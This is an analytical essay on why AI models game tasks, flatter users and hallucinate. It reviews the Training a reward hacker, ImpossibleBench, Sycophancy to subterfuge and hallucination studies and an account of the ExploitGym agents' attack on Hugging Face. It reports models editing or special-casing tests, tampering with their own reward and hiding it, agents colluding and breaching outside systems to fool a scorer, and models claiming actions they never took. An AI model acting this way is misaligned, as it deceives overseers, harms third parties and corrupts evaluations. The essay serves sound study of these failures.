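*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* tests the opposite condition, in which every final answer that training reinforces is honest. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with a few tests each. One test per problem was wrong, so the model had to special-case its solution to pass them all. A system prompt encouraged this by saying the model would not be rewarded otherwise, and the model special-cased 28% of the time.

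The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, filtered out cheats with another language model, and removed two or three more that they found by hand. This left 146 honest solutions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these, but replaced the prompt that had encouraged cheating with a neutral one. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased significantly more often than before training. When they kept the original prompt in the training data, it special-cased less often.

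The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer, which was also in the training text. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered working around the wrong test but still wrote the correct program. Fine-tuning taught the model to reason this way without any encouragement from the prompt, and on other problems it cheated after doing so.

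In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with, but every model cheated more after this training than after training that kept the original prompt. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own writing. However, the researchers did not train on the answers without the reasoning, so they did not show that the reasoning caused the effect.

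The researchers say this result is different from goal misgeneralization, even though the model received correct labels and still misbehaved. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so there was no new situation for the model to misgeneralize to.

The result isn't ordinary reward exploitation either, because none of the reinforced answers contained a cheat. The training signal was correct if one counts only the final answers, but training also reinforced reasoning that dwelt on cheating, which the developer of a real product would not have wanted. Cases like this should be counted in a separate category.

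A model's cheating in deployment doesn't prove that a faulty reward reinforced cheating in training, because the model in this experiment cheated more after training that contained no cheats. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. The researchers demonstrated it only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

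### Measuring task gaming with impossible tests

Most outside evidence about cheating comes from finished models whose training rewards are secret. ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al.), the most careful measurement of this kind, alters the tests in two established sets of programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. A "one-off" change alters one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. A "conflicting" change adds a second test that requires a different answer from the first. A model can pass only by violating the specification, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

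The simpler set has 103 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. The other has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, each of which requires fixing a fault in a real software project with many files. In the main experiments, models had instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to tailor the code to it. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

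Besides special-casing tests, models cheated by editing the tests, redefining equality so that every comparison came out true, and keeping a count of calls so that the same input could produce different outputs. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. Recording only special-casing would therefore capture a much smaller share of the cheating by some models than by others, even where their overall cheating rates were similar.

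The experiments that changed the instructions are the most useful for finding a cause. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which is impossible on these problems. A model that special-cased the tests was therefore following one of its two instructions, which makes it a poor example of pursuing an unintended goal. But both models cheated at rates similar to these under the next prompt, which dropped the demand to pass the tests, so the contradictory instruction can't be the whole explanation.

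Zhong and colleagues also let models submit a short message that asked for human help and ended the task. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. These results show that the two OpenAI models were capable of doing what the instructions asked. They also count against the idea that those models pursue a passing result above all else, since asking for help gives up the chance of one. A weaker proxy goal fits them better, such as passing the tests when there is no approved way to stop. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, so "pass the tests" remains a reasonable description of its goal.

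Allowing several submissions with feedback raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models. This is a small increase of the kind one might expect if persistence were the cause and models cheated more as honest attempts failed. But models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, so cheating doesn't look like a last resort. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a hard task a model needs time to understand the code even in order to cheat. Because every task is impossible, the benchmark can't show whether a model would also cheat where an honest solution was available.

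Some of the passes may also be misunderstandings. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database program prefer new option names over outdated ones, but a test passed only if the program did the reverse. The model followed the test and said this preserved compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up an excuse or misread the task. They count the pass as cheating because it violates the specification. That rule is fair for a benchmark, but a sincere misreading would be a capability failure.

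ImpossibleBench measures only whether a model games a task, so the cause of any case taken from it should be counted as undecided unless the developer supplies the model's training records.

Taken with the controlled experiments, though, it does suggest what those records would need to contain. Task gaming can have at least four causes, and each would leave different evidence:

| Cause of the task gaming | What training rewarded | Evidence that would favour it |
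|---|---|---|
| Reward exploitation | Cheating | Cheats scored well in training, and a model trained with the loopholes closed doesn't cheat |
| Goal misgeneralization | Honest work only | Cheats were absent or very rare in training, and one proxy goal predicts where the model cheats |
| Reinforced reasoning | Honest answers, along with reasoning that dwelt on cheating | Cheating falls after retraining on the same answers without that reasoning |
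| Conflicting instructions | Following instructions | Cheating stops when the prompt says which instruction has priority |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which an agent exploits a specified weakness in a program and retrieves a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is a good test of the classification because people gave it several labels and outsiders learned far more about it than they usually do about such cases.

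Early accounts described an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and that they might not have regarded this as cheating. OpenAI had said that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. It also reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside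 their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The evidence for this aim is unusually good because the agents held a mistaken belief. They had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the weakness. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had no such check, and the flags the agents already had would have earned full marks. Trying to get the right answer and trying to get a pass from the scorer normally lead to the same behaviour. Here the two aims led to different behaviour, as the rival goals did in CoinRun's permeable-wall test, and what the agents did fits the second aim.

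METR cautions that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis behind its findings, because the investigators could not read so much material themselves. These agents made errors, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found no specific case in which it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, filed the behaviour under "reward hacking". It says the agents sought to cheat by finding the solutions online, which METR considered the less important motive. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both labels are accurate, but "misaligned" doesn't identify a cause, and the technical report's definition of reward hacking covers both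 task gaming and reward exploitation.

The incident was certainly task gaming. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, so there is no doubt about what OpenAI intended. It is slightly harder to establish that the agents were capable of the intended behavior, because many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. But OpenAI wanted an agent with an impossible task to stay within bounds and fail, and its models can do that. In preliminary experiments after the incident, their tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround its commercial products.

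OpenAI gives evidence about the training signal of a kind developers seldom publish. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from past training, it found that cheating of this general kind had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. Agents also received rewards after probing off-limits parts of their environment, and this too became more common in one of those runs. These are cases of reward exploitation, and they support the explanation METR had offered a year earlier for cheating in general.

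The agents' persistence is one of two other features of the incident that look more like goal misgeneralization. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, and agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could reason. One would expect this pattern if training had correctly rewarded models for not giving up, but also if a model had learned that cheating is rewarded when honest work fails, so the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

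The other feature is collaboration. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool, and it believes that their improvised communication began as a generalization from that training. If the rewards for using the tool were correct, the first agents to set up an unapproved channel were good candidates for goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI also found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training, and that training then reinforced this. Anyone who classified the behaviour from the July transcripts alone would miss that its cause had changed by then.

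How much each cause contributed is still undecided. The agreement between METR and OpenAI excluded the behaviour's origins in training from the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions that METR thinks a full inquiry should answer, including whether specific reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. OpenAI's figures show that cheating became more common while some of it was earning rewards, but they don't show how many agents would have joined the attack if cheating had never been rewarded. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a similar model with the known loopholes closed and give it the same impossible tasks.

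For now, the fairest way to record the case is as task gaming, with reward exploitation as a documented cause and goal misgeneralization as a possible contributor through the agents' persistence and collaboration. It doesn't belong in a count of deployed failures under either heading, because METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, but in a test for which OpenAI had switched off some of the product's safeguards.

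## Re-examining cases filed as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a symptom label and leaves the cause open. Raters may have preferred flattering answers, and the model learned to exploit that preference, which is reward exploitation. But a chatbot could also have learned to flatter from ratings that were entirely correct. If the users in its training data were usually right, agreeing with them and telling the truth would have earned the same reward, much as running right and reaching the coin did in CoinRun. A model with the proxy goal of agreeing would fail only when a user was wrong.

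Most of the literature assumes that the reward was at fault. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classifies sycophancy as reward hacking because the model exploits features that correlated with reward in training. That description also fits goal misgeneralization, since a proxy goal correlates with reward in training too. To choose between the two explanations, an investigator has to find out why agreement earned high rewards.

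### What raters and preference models favoured

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways. The assistants praised a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the researchers challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error. The researchers used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly when asked, so these errors were not capability failures.

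"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer the more truthful answer.

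This is evidence against the idea that agreement was rewarded only because users were usually right, since the analysis held truthfulness constant. But the control is imperfect, because where GPT-4 failed to detect that an answer was false, agreement with a well-informed user could have been a proxy for accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) used in training Claude 2 on replies to 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The 95% and 45% figures probably overstate the appeal of ordinary flattery, because the researchers had picked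 the best of 4,096 attempts, which made the sycophantic replies unusually persuasive.

The results point to a faulty reward because they show a real training signal scoring the bad behaviour above the good. They don't show that this signal produced all the sycophancy in the finished models. Some was already there when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and fine-tuning contributed.

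### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

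A longer post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what changed in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

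Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this problem. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment judged replies to someone else's misconception, whereas ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that a reward becomes more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it.

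OpenAI tested the update before release, but none of its tests for deployment tracked sycophancy:

| Test | What it measured | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model | Approval was also what the new reward signal measured |
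| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users |

The trial could not be an independent check, because if users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs-ups will do well in a test that counts them. The safety tests that could have blocked the release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were also unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users.

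These disclosures answer most of the four questions for judging a failure. OpenAI's published guidelines, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The model was probably capable of better behaviour, since the previous version had been more balanced and the new system prompt removed much of the harm. OpenAI says the training signal from user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift.

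An outsider can therefore record the update as a probable case of reward exploitation, but not a confirmed one, because OpenAI published no weights for its reward signals, no scores for sycophantic answers and no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs ratings.

The disclosures are also consistent with some generalization. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. If few of the rated conversations sought such advice, the model may have learned to please users in ordinary conversations and then done the same with people in distress. Even so, the encouragement it gave them would result from reward exploitation, because faulty feedback taught it to please users.

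### Sycophancy that spreads beyond its training

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) shows that such a habit can spread to more serious cheating. Researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from echoing users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that set its own reward, which they had never done in training. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt to change its reward in 100,000 trials.

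Training the sycophancy away substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, so the two behaviours were connected. However, the 45 cases came after the whole curriculum, so they don't measure what sycophancy alone would lead to. The setting was also artificial. Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden place to write out its plans. Anthropic made no claim about how production models behave. Because the rewards were wrong from the first environment, the experiment can't show whether correct feedback would produce sycophancy.

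A later experiment used a training signal that was much closer to correct. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 real exchanges to be warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the results and tested them on factual and medical questions. The warm models made about 7 percentage points more errors than the originals on plain questions and 11 points more when the user stated a false belief, so nearly two-thirds of the 11-point gap was present even when there was no belief to agree with.

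The models seem to have kept their general ability, since four of the five did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Fine-tuning in general was not the cause either. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these cold versions made fewer errors than the warm ones and sometimes fewer than the originals.

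The proxy goal here could be keeping the user comfortable. That goal fits the training data if the original replies were sound, but it produces errors when comfort and accuracy conflict. Before classifying these errors as goal misgeneralization, an investigator would have to read the rewritten replies to mistaken users. If making the replies warmer also made them more approving of the mistakes, the training signal was partly at fault.

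Sycophancy also appears in personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to compare with. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people who had answered the same questions. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, against 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, against 60%. In the preference datasets it examined, the preferred answers contained more validation than the rejected ones but did not accept the user's framing more often. These ratings could therefore explain why models validate users, but not why they accept users' framing.

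Some of this behaviour may not be a failure. *FIGS* (2026), a newer evaluation, points out that the validation score counts any acknowledgement of a user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. It also found high framing scores for correct replies.

### The stage of training that taught it

Two recent studies of open models suggest that preference ratings are often not the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after each stage of training in three models whose developers had published their methods and most of their data. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The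 models already tended to accept a user's framing after pretraining.

This doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models generated many of their example answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those larger models had been through preference training themselves and could have passed on what they learned from it.

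Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages of training. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim about the answer, even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards it, more so if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But these models largely kept their answers when a user merely objected afterwards. Every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained original, even among answers that the models had held equally firmly.

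Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models yielded much more readily, but the study's simulated users escalated from a simple objection to detailed arguments and citations. A model that yields to a false citation may be responding to apparent evidence, so an investigator should record how the user objected.

Deference that comes from pretraining resembles Codex's tendency to continue buggy code with more bugs, since a professor's answer is likely to come next in ordinary text. Giving way to a user in conversation must come from later stages of training, and records of that behavior are the ones to examine first.

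One result from Yang and colleagues is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization. OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users' opinions rose by 11.7 percentage points during its last training stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, more than in any earlier stage. Rewards for correct answers to mathematical problems, for example, wouldn't favour agreement about politics or philosophy. But the same stage had little effect on another model's tendency to agree with users' opinions (Tülu 3), and someone would need to inspect OLMo 3's rewards to rule out a direct incentive to agree.

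### Comparing preference scores with behaviour

A developer that has kept its preference model can test the explanations directly. It collects honest and sycophantic answers to two sets of prompts, one similar to those raters saw in training and one that differs in some important way. It then scores the answers with the preference model and measures how often the finished model answers each prompt sycophantically. If the preference model scores the honest answers higher but the finished model still gives sycophantic ones, the case for goal misgeneralization is stronger.

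The sycophantic and honest answers being compared have to be of similar quality. The preference model for Claude 2 nearly always scored sycophantic answers above bare corrections but usually scored them below corrections with an explanation, so a tester could get almost any result by choosing a weak or a strong honest answer. One answer of each kind is also too few. Shapira and colleagues, who used 64 of each per prompt, show that a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can make training increase sycophancy even when honest answers score better on average.

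Their analysis also gives the rate of sycophancy to expect. In an idealized version of preference training with two possible answers,

new odds of sycophancy = old odds × e^(β × gap),

where the gap is the sycophantic answer's score minus the honest answer's, and β is the strength of the training. Suppose that β is 1 and that a model flattered users 30% of the time before preference training, which is odds of 0.43. If the honest answer scores 2.0 and the sycophantic one 0.5, the gap is −1.5. The odds fall to about 0.096, or a rate of 9%.

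The figures in this table are invented. In the familiar situation, a user gets a fact wrong. In the unfamiliar one, an upset user describes a reckless plan to leave a job.

| Invented model | Situation | Honest score | Sycophantic score | Expected sycophancy | Observed sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar | 2.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 10% |
| A | Unfamiliar | 1.6 | 0.6 | 14% | 60% |
| B | Familiar | 1.0 | 1.8 | 49% | 50% |
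| B | Unfamiliar | 1.6 | 0.6 | 14% | 60% |
| C | Familiar | 2.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 10% |
| C | Unfamiliar | 1.0 | 1.8 | 49% | 50% |

Model A is the best candidate for goal misgeneralization. Its reward favoured honesty in both situations, but it learned to be honest only in the familiar one. Perhaps raters had correctly rewarded encouragement for sensible plans, and training contained no reckless ones. The developer could test whether the model learned encouragement as a proxy goal by giving it sensible and reckless plans from both calm and upset users.

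Model B behaves just as badly in the unfamiliar situation, but its reward already favoured sycophancy in the familiar one, so its failure is better recorded as a consequence of reward exploitation. Model C's preference model gives higher scores to flattery in a situation that raters never saw. This is reward exploitation if reinforcement learning included such prompts. If it didn't, those scores could not have shaped model C's behaviour, and the cause is undecided.

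The rate before preference training matters too. If model A had still flattered upset users 30% of the time, as it did before that training, the training might not have affected that situation. The developer would then need to look for the cause in pretraining or in the example answers.

Shapira and colleagues have measured parts of this comparison. Using public reward models and factual questions, they found that agreeing with a user's mistake scored higher than correcting it on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a reward model pick the best of several answers. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, as their analysis predicts. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but they report its rate only for all the prompts together. Splitting that rate by prompt would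 show whether sycophancy also increased where the reward favoured honesty.

Sharma and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in 2023. When they used the Claude 2 preference model to select the best of up to 32 answers about wrongly attributed poems, the selected answers repeated the user's error less often. The reward therefore seems to have favoured honesty about the poems, yet during reinforcement learning with the same preference model, the trained model repeated the error more often. However, the researchers had sampled the answers from a different model, and rewards for agreement on other prompts could have taught the habit, as with model B.

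OpenAI could still run the comparison on the withdrawn GPT-4o update if it has kept the model and the reward signals. It would have to score the answers with the combined reward, because the thumbs ratings alone could favour a sycophantic answer even when the combined reward favoured an honest one.

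## Re-examining cases filed as hallucination

A sycophantic model gives the answer its user wants, but models also state falsehoods that nobody wanted. An incident database can file all of these under one category for false information, although they have at least three different causes:

- Missing information: the model never learned the fact and could not tell that it hadn't.
- Unused information: the model had what it needed but failed to use it.
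- Avoidable guess: the model answered confidently although it could have told that it did not know.

Only an avoidable guess is a candidate for goal misgeneralization.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The model evidently lacked the fact, but these answers don't show whether it could have recognized that it didn't know.

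Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and correctly counts one. Kalai and colleagues therefore think the main problem was that DeepSeek-V3 was a poor model for the task. That makes the wrong count a capability failure, unless DeepSeek-V3 could have detected that its count was unreliable.

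The test for consistency works slightly differently with guesses, because a model with the proxy goal of always giving an answer will predictably answer but may invent a different date each time. Three different birthdays are therefore compatible with a single goal. If a model gives the same false answer every time, it may instead have learned the error from its training text.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

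Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if every training text were true. They compare writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A language model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. A model that often accepts falsehoods in this test is giving them substantial probability, so it will also write them. The result is approximately

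rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate on the test.

The exact version subtracts two corrections. One is small when possible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and the other when the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so on birthdays missing from the training data, a model can do no better than chance on the test. Its error rate is then about 50%, so nearly all the birthdays it states will be false. A related result covers facts seen only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

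Pretraining can explain hallucinations without a proxy goal. A model could avoid them by always replying "I don't know", but it would then be bad at predicting text, which is what pretraining teaches. Later training could teach it not to answer when it is unsure, so an investigator still needs to explain why models so often guess after that training.

### How scoring can reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on the way tests are scored. Suppose a model is 30% confident in an answer. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, guessing averages 0.3 points and abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should abstain.

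Under the first rule, guessing is better than abstaining at any confidence above zero. With the penalty of 3, it is better only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented details.

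If a developer used the first rule in training, on questions the model could not reliably answer, then training rewarded guessing and the resulting hallucinations are reward exploitation. However, Kalai and colleagues' evidence is about public benchmarks, and although three of the four worked at OpenAI, they do not report how it or any other company scored answers in training. A developer that chooses which version to release by benchmark score will also favour models that guess, but that selection is weaker evidence of what caused the hallucinations than the training rewards would be.

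OpenAI's results on PersonQA, its internal test of questions about people, illustrate how much the scoring rule matters. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes them from the company's system card. The last two columns below show these results with penalties applied, assuming both rates are shares of all questions.

| Model | Right (score with no penalty) | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
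|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.40 |
| o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | −0.12 | −1.08 |

With no penalty, o3 beats the older o1, but with either penalty o1 beats o3. OpenAI explained that o3 tends to make more claims, so it makes more accurate claims and more false ones. A developer that rewarded accuracy alone would have preferred o3's behaviour. This is consistent with a faulty reward but doesn't confirm one, and OpenAI said more research was needed to understand the cause.

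The scoring rule explains hopeless guesses less convincingly. A random birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing earns less than 0.003 points on average. Perhaps a model learns to guess on questions where guessing often earns points, and then keeps guessing on questions where it has almost no chance of being right. That behavior would still result from reward exploitation.

Correct feedback could also produce a model that guesses. If a developer penalised errors properly but trained the model only on questions it could answer, a model that always answered would earn the same reward as one that answered only when it knew. The model that always answered would then invent answers when users asked about something it didn't know. If it could have recognised that it didn't know the answer, this would be goal misgeneralization. An investigator therefore needs to know the scoring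 rule and how many training questions the model couldn't answer.

### Whether models register their own ignorance

Researchers often use probes to test whether a model could have recognized that it didn't know an answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

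Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested probes on six open-weight models and six datasets. Probes trained on one set of mathematical problems with missing information scored 0.77 to 0.97 on other such sets. The range was 0.77 to 0.90 for questions about a passage that did not contain the answer. Probes for "known unknowns", which involve a gap in knowledge, transferred poorly to mathematics. That difference shrank when the researchers controlled for wording, and it varied by model layer, so they consider it unresolved.

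A number missing from a math problem is a different kind of gap from a birthday the model never learned. A model that recognizes one may not recognize the other, so an investigator needs evidence about the kind of gap involved in the case.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studies models that reason before answering. The researchers stopped the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. They also asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable, since it might say only "I don't know" by chance. They trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions and tested them on another 200. The model's hidden states contained signs that a question was unanswerable, but its final answer did not always reflect them.

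Probes can also give early warning of errors on answerable questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe to hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning. On 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that read only the text. Only 45 of the eventual answers were wrong, so the size of the probe's advantage is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21).

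The design of *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) is particularly well suited to identifying avoidable guesses. The study excluded questions that a chat model refused and looked for signs of uncertainty, present before the model began to answer, that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Including the refusals would have made the task easier, but refusals don't need explaining here.

Even an excellent probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may be unable to act on it. The evidence is stronger if the model abstains after a small change to the prompt, as in the capability test used for other failures. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) added a hint that a question might be unanswerable. Models became better at detecting unanswerable questions, and their performance on answerable ones mostly fell only slightly, so the hint did more than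 make them refuse indiscriminately. Anyone who can still run a model could try a similar test with Kalai and colleagues' penalties, by stating several thresholds and checking whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises.

OpenAI has also fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to confess when it breaks rules. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases across five evaluations, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. This means it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also wrongly confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it had not hallucinated. These proportions are approximate because the published shares add up to only 95.3%. The model could often recognise an invention afterwards, but checking a finished answer may be easier than detecting a lack of knowledge before answering.

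### Reports of actions that never happened

Invented actions are better candidates for re-examination than invented facts because the model needs no obscure knowledge to avoid them. If it reports running a program, the conversation usually contains a record of whether it did.

The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes an early example involving o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI researchers asked it for a brownie recipe with online references. Its private reasoning included the fact that it couldn't access web addresses, but it went ahead without telling the user. This is better evidence than a probe can provide, because the obstacle was written out in the model's reasoning. However, it is one transcript, and it doesn't show whether training had rewarded the model for going ahead.

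In April 2025, the research group Transluce found that o3 hallucinated actions it claimed to have taken while trying to solve tasks. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a newsletter post, suggests that training may have rewarded successful tool calls and sometimes counted a fake call as a real one. That would make the behavior reward exploitation, but the explanation is an outsider's guess.

At least two other explanations are possible. The model may have been imitating programmers, who often write about code they have run, in which case the habit came from pretraining. The other possibility is goal misgeneralization. If the tools always worked in training, every rewarded report of finished work was true, and the model could have learned to report success as the normal end of a task, then continued to do so when it had no working tool.

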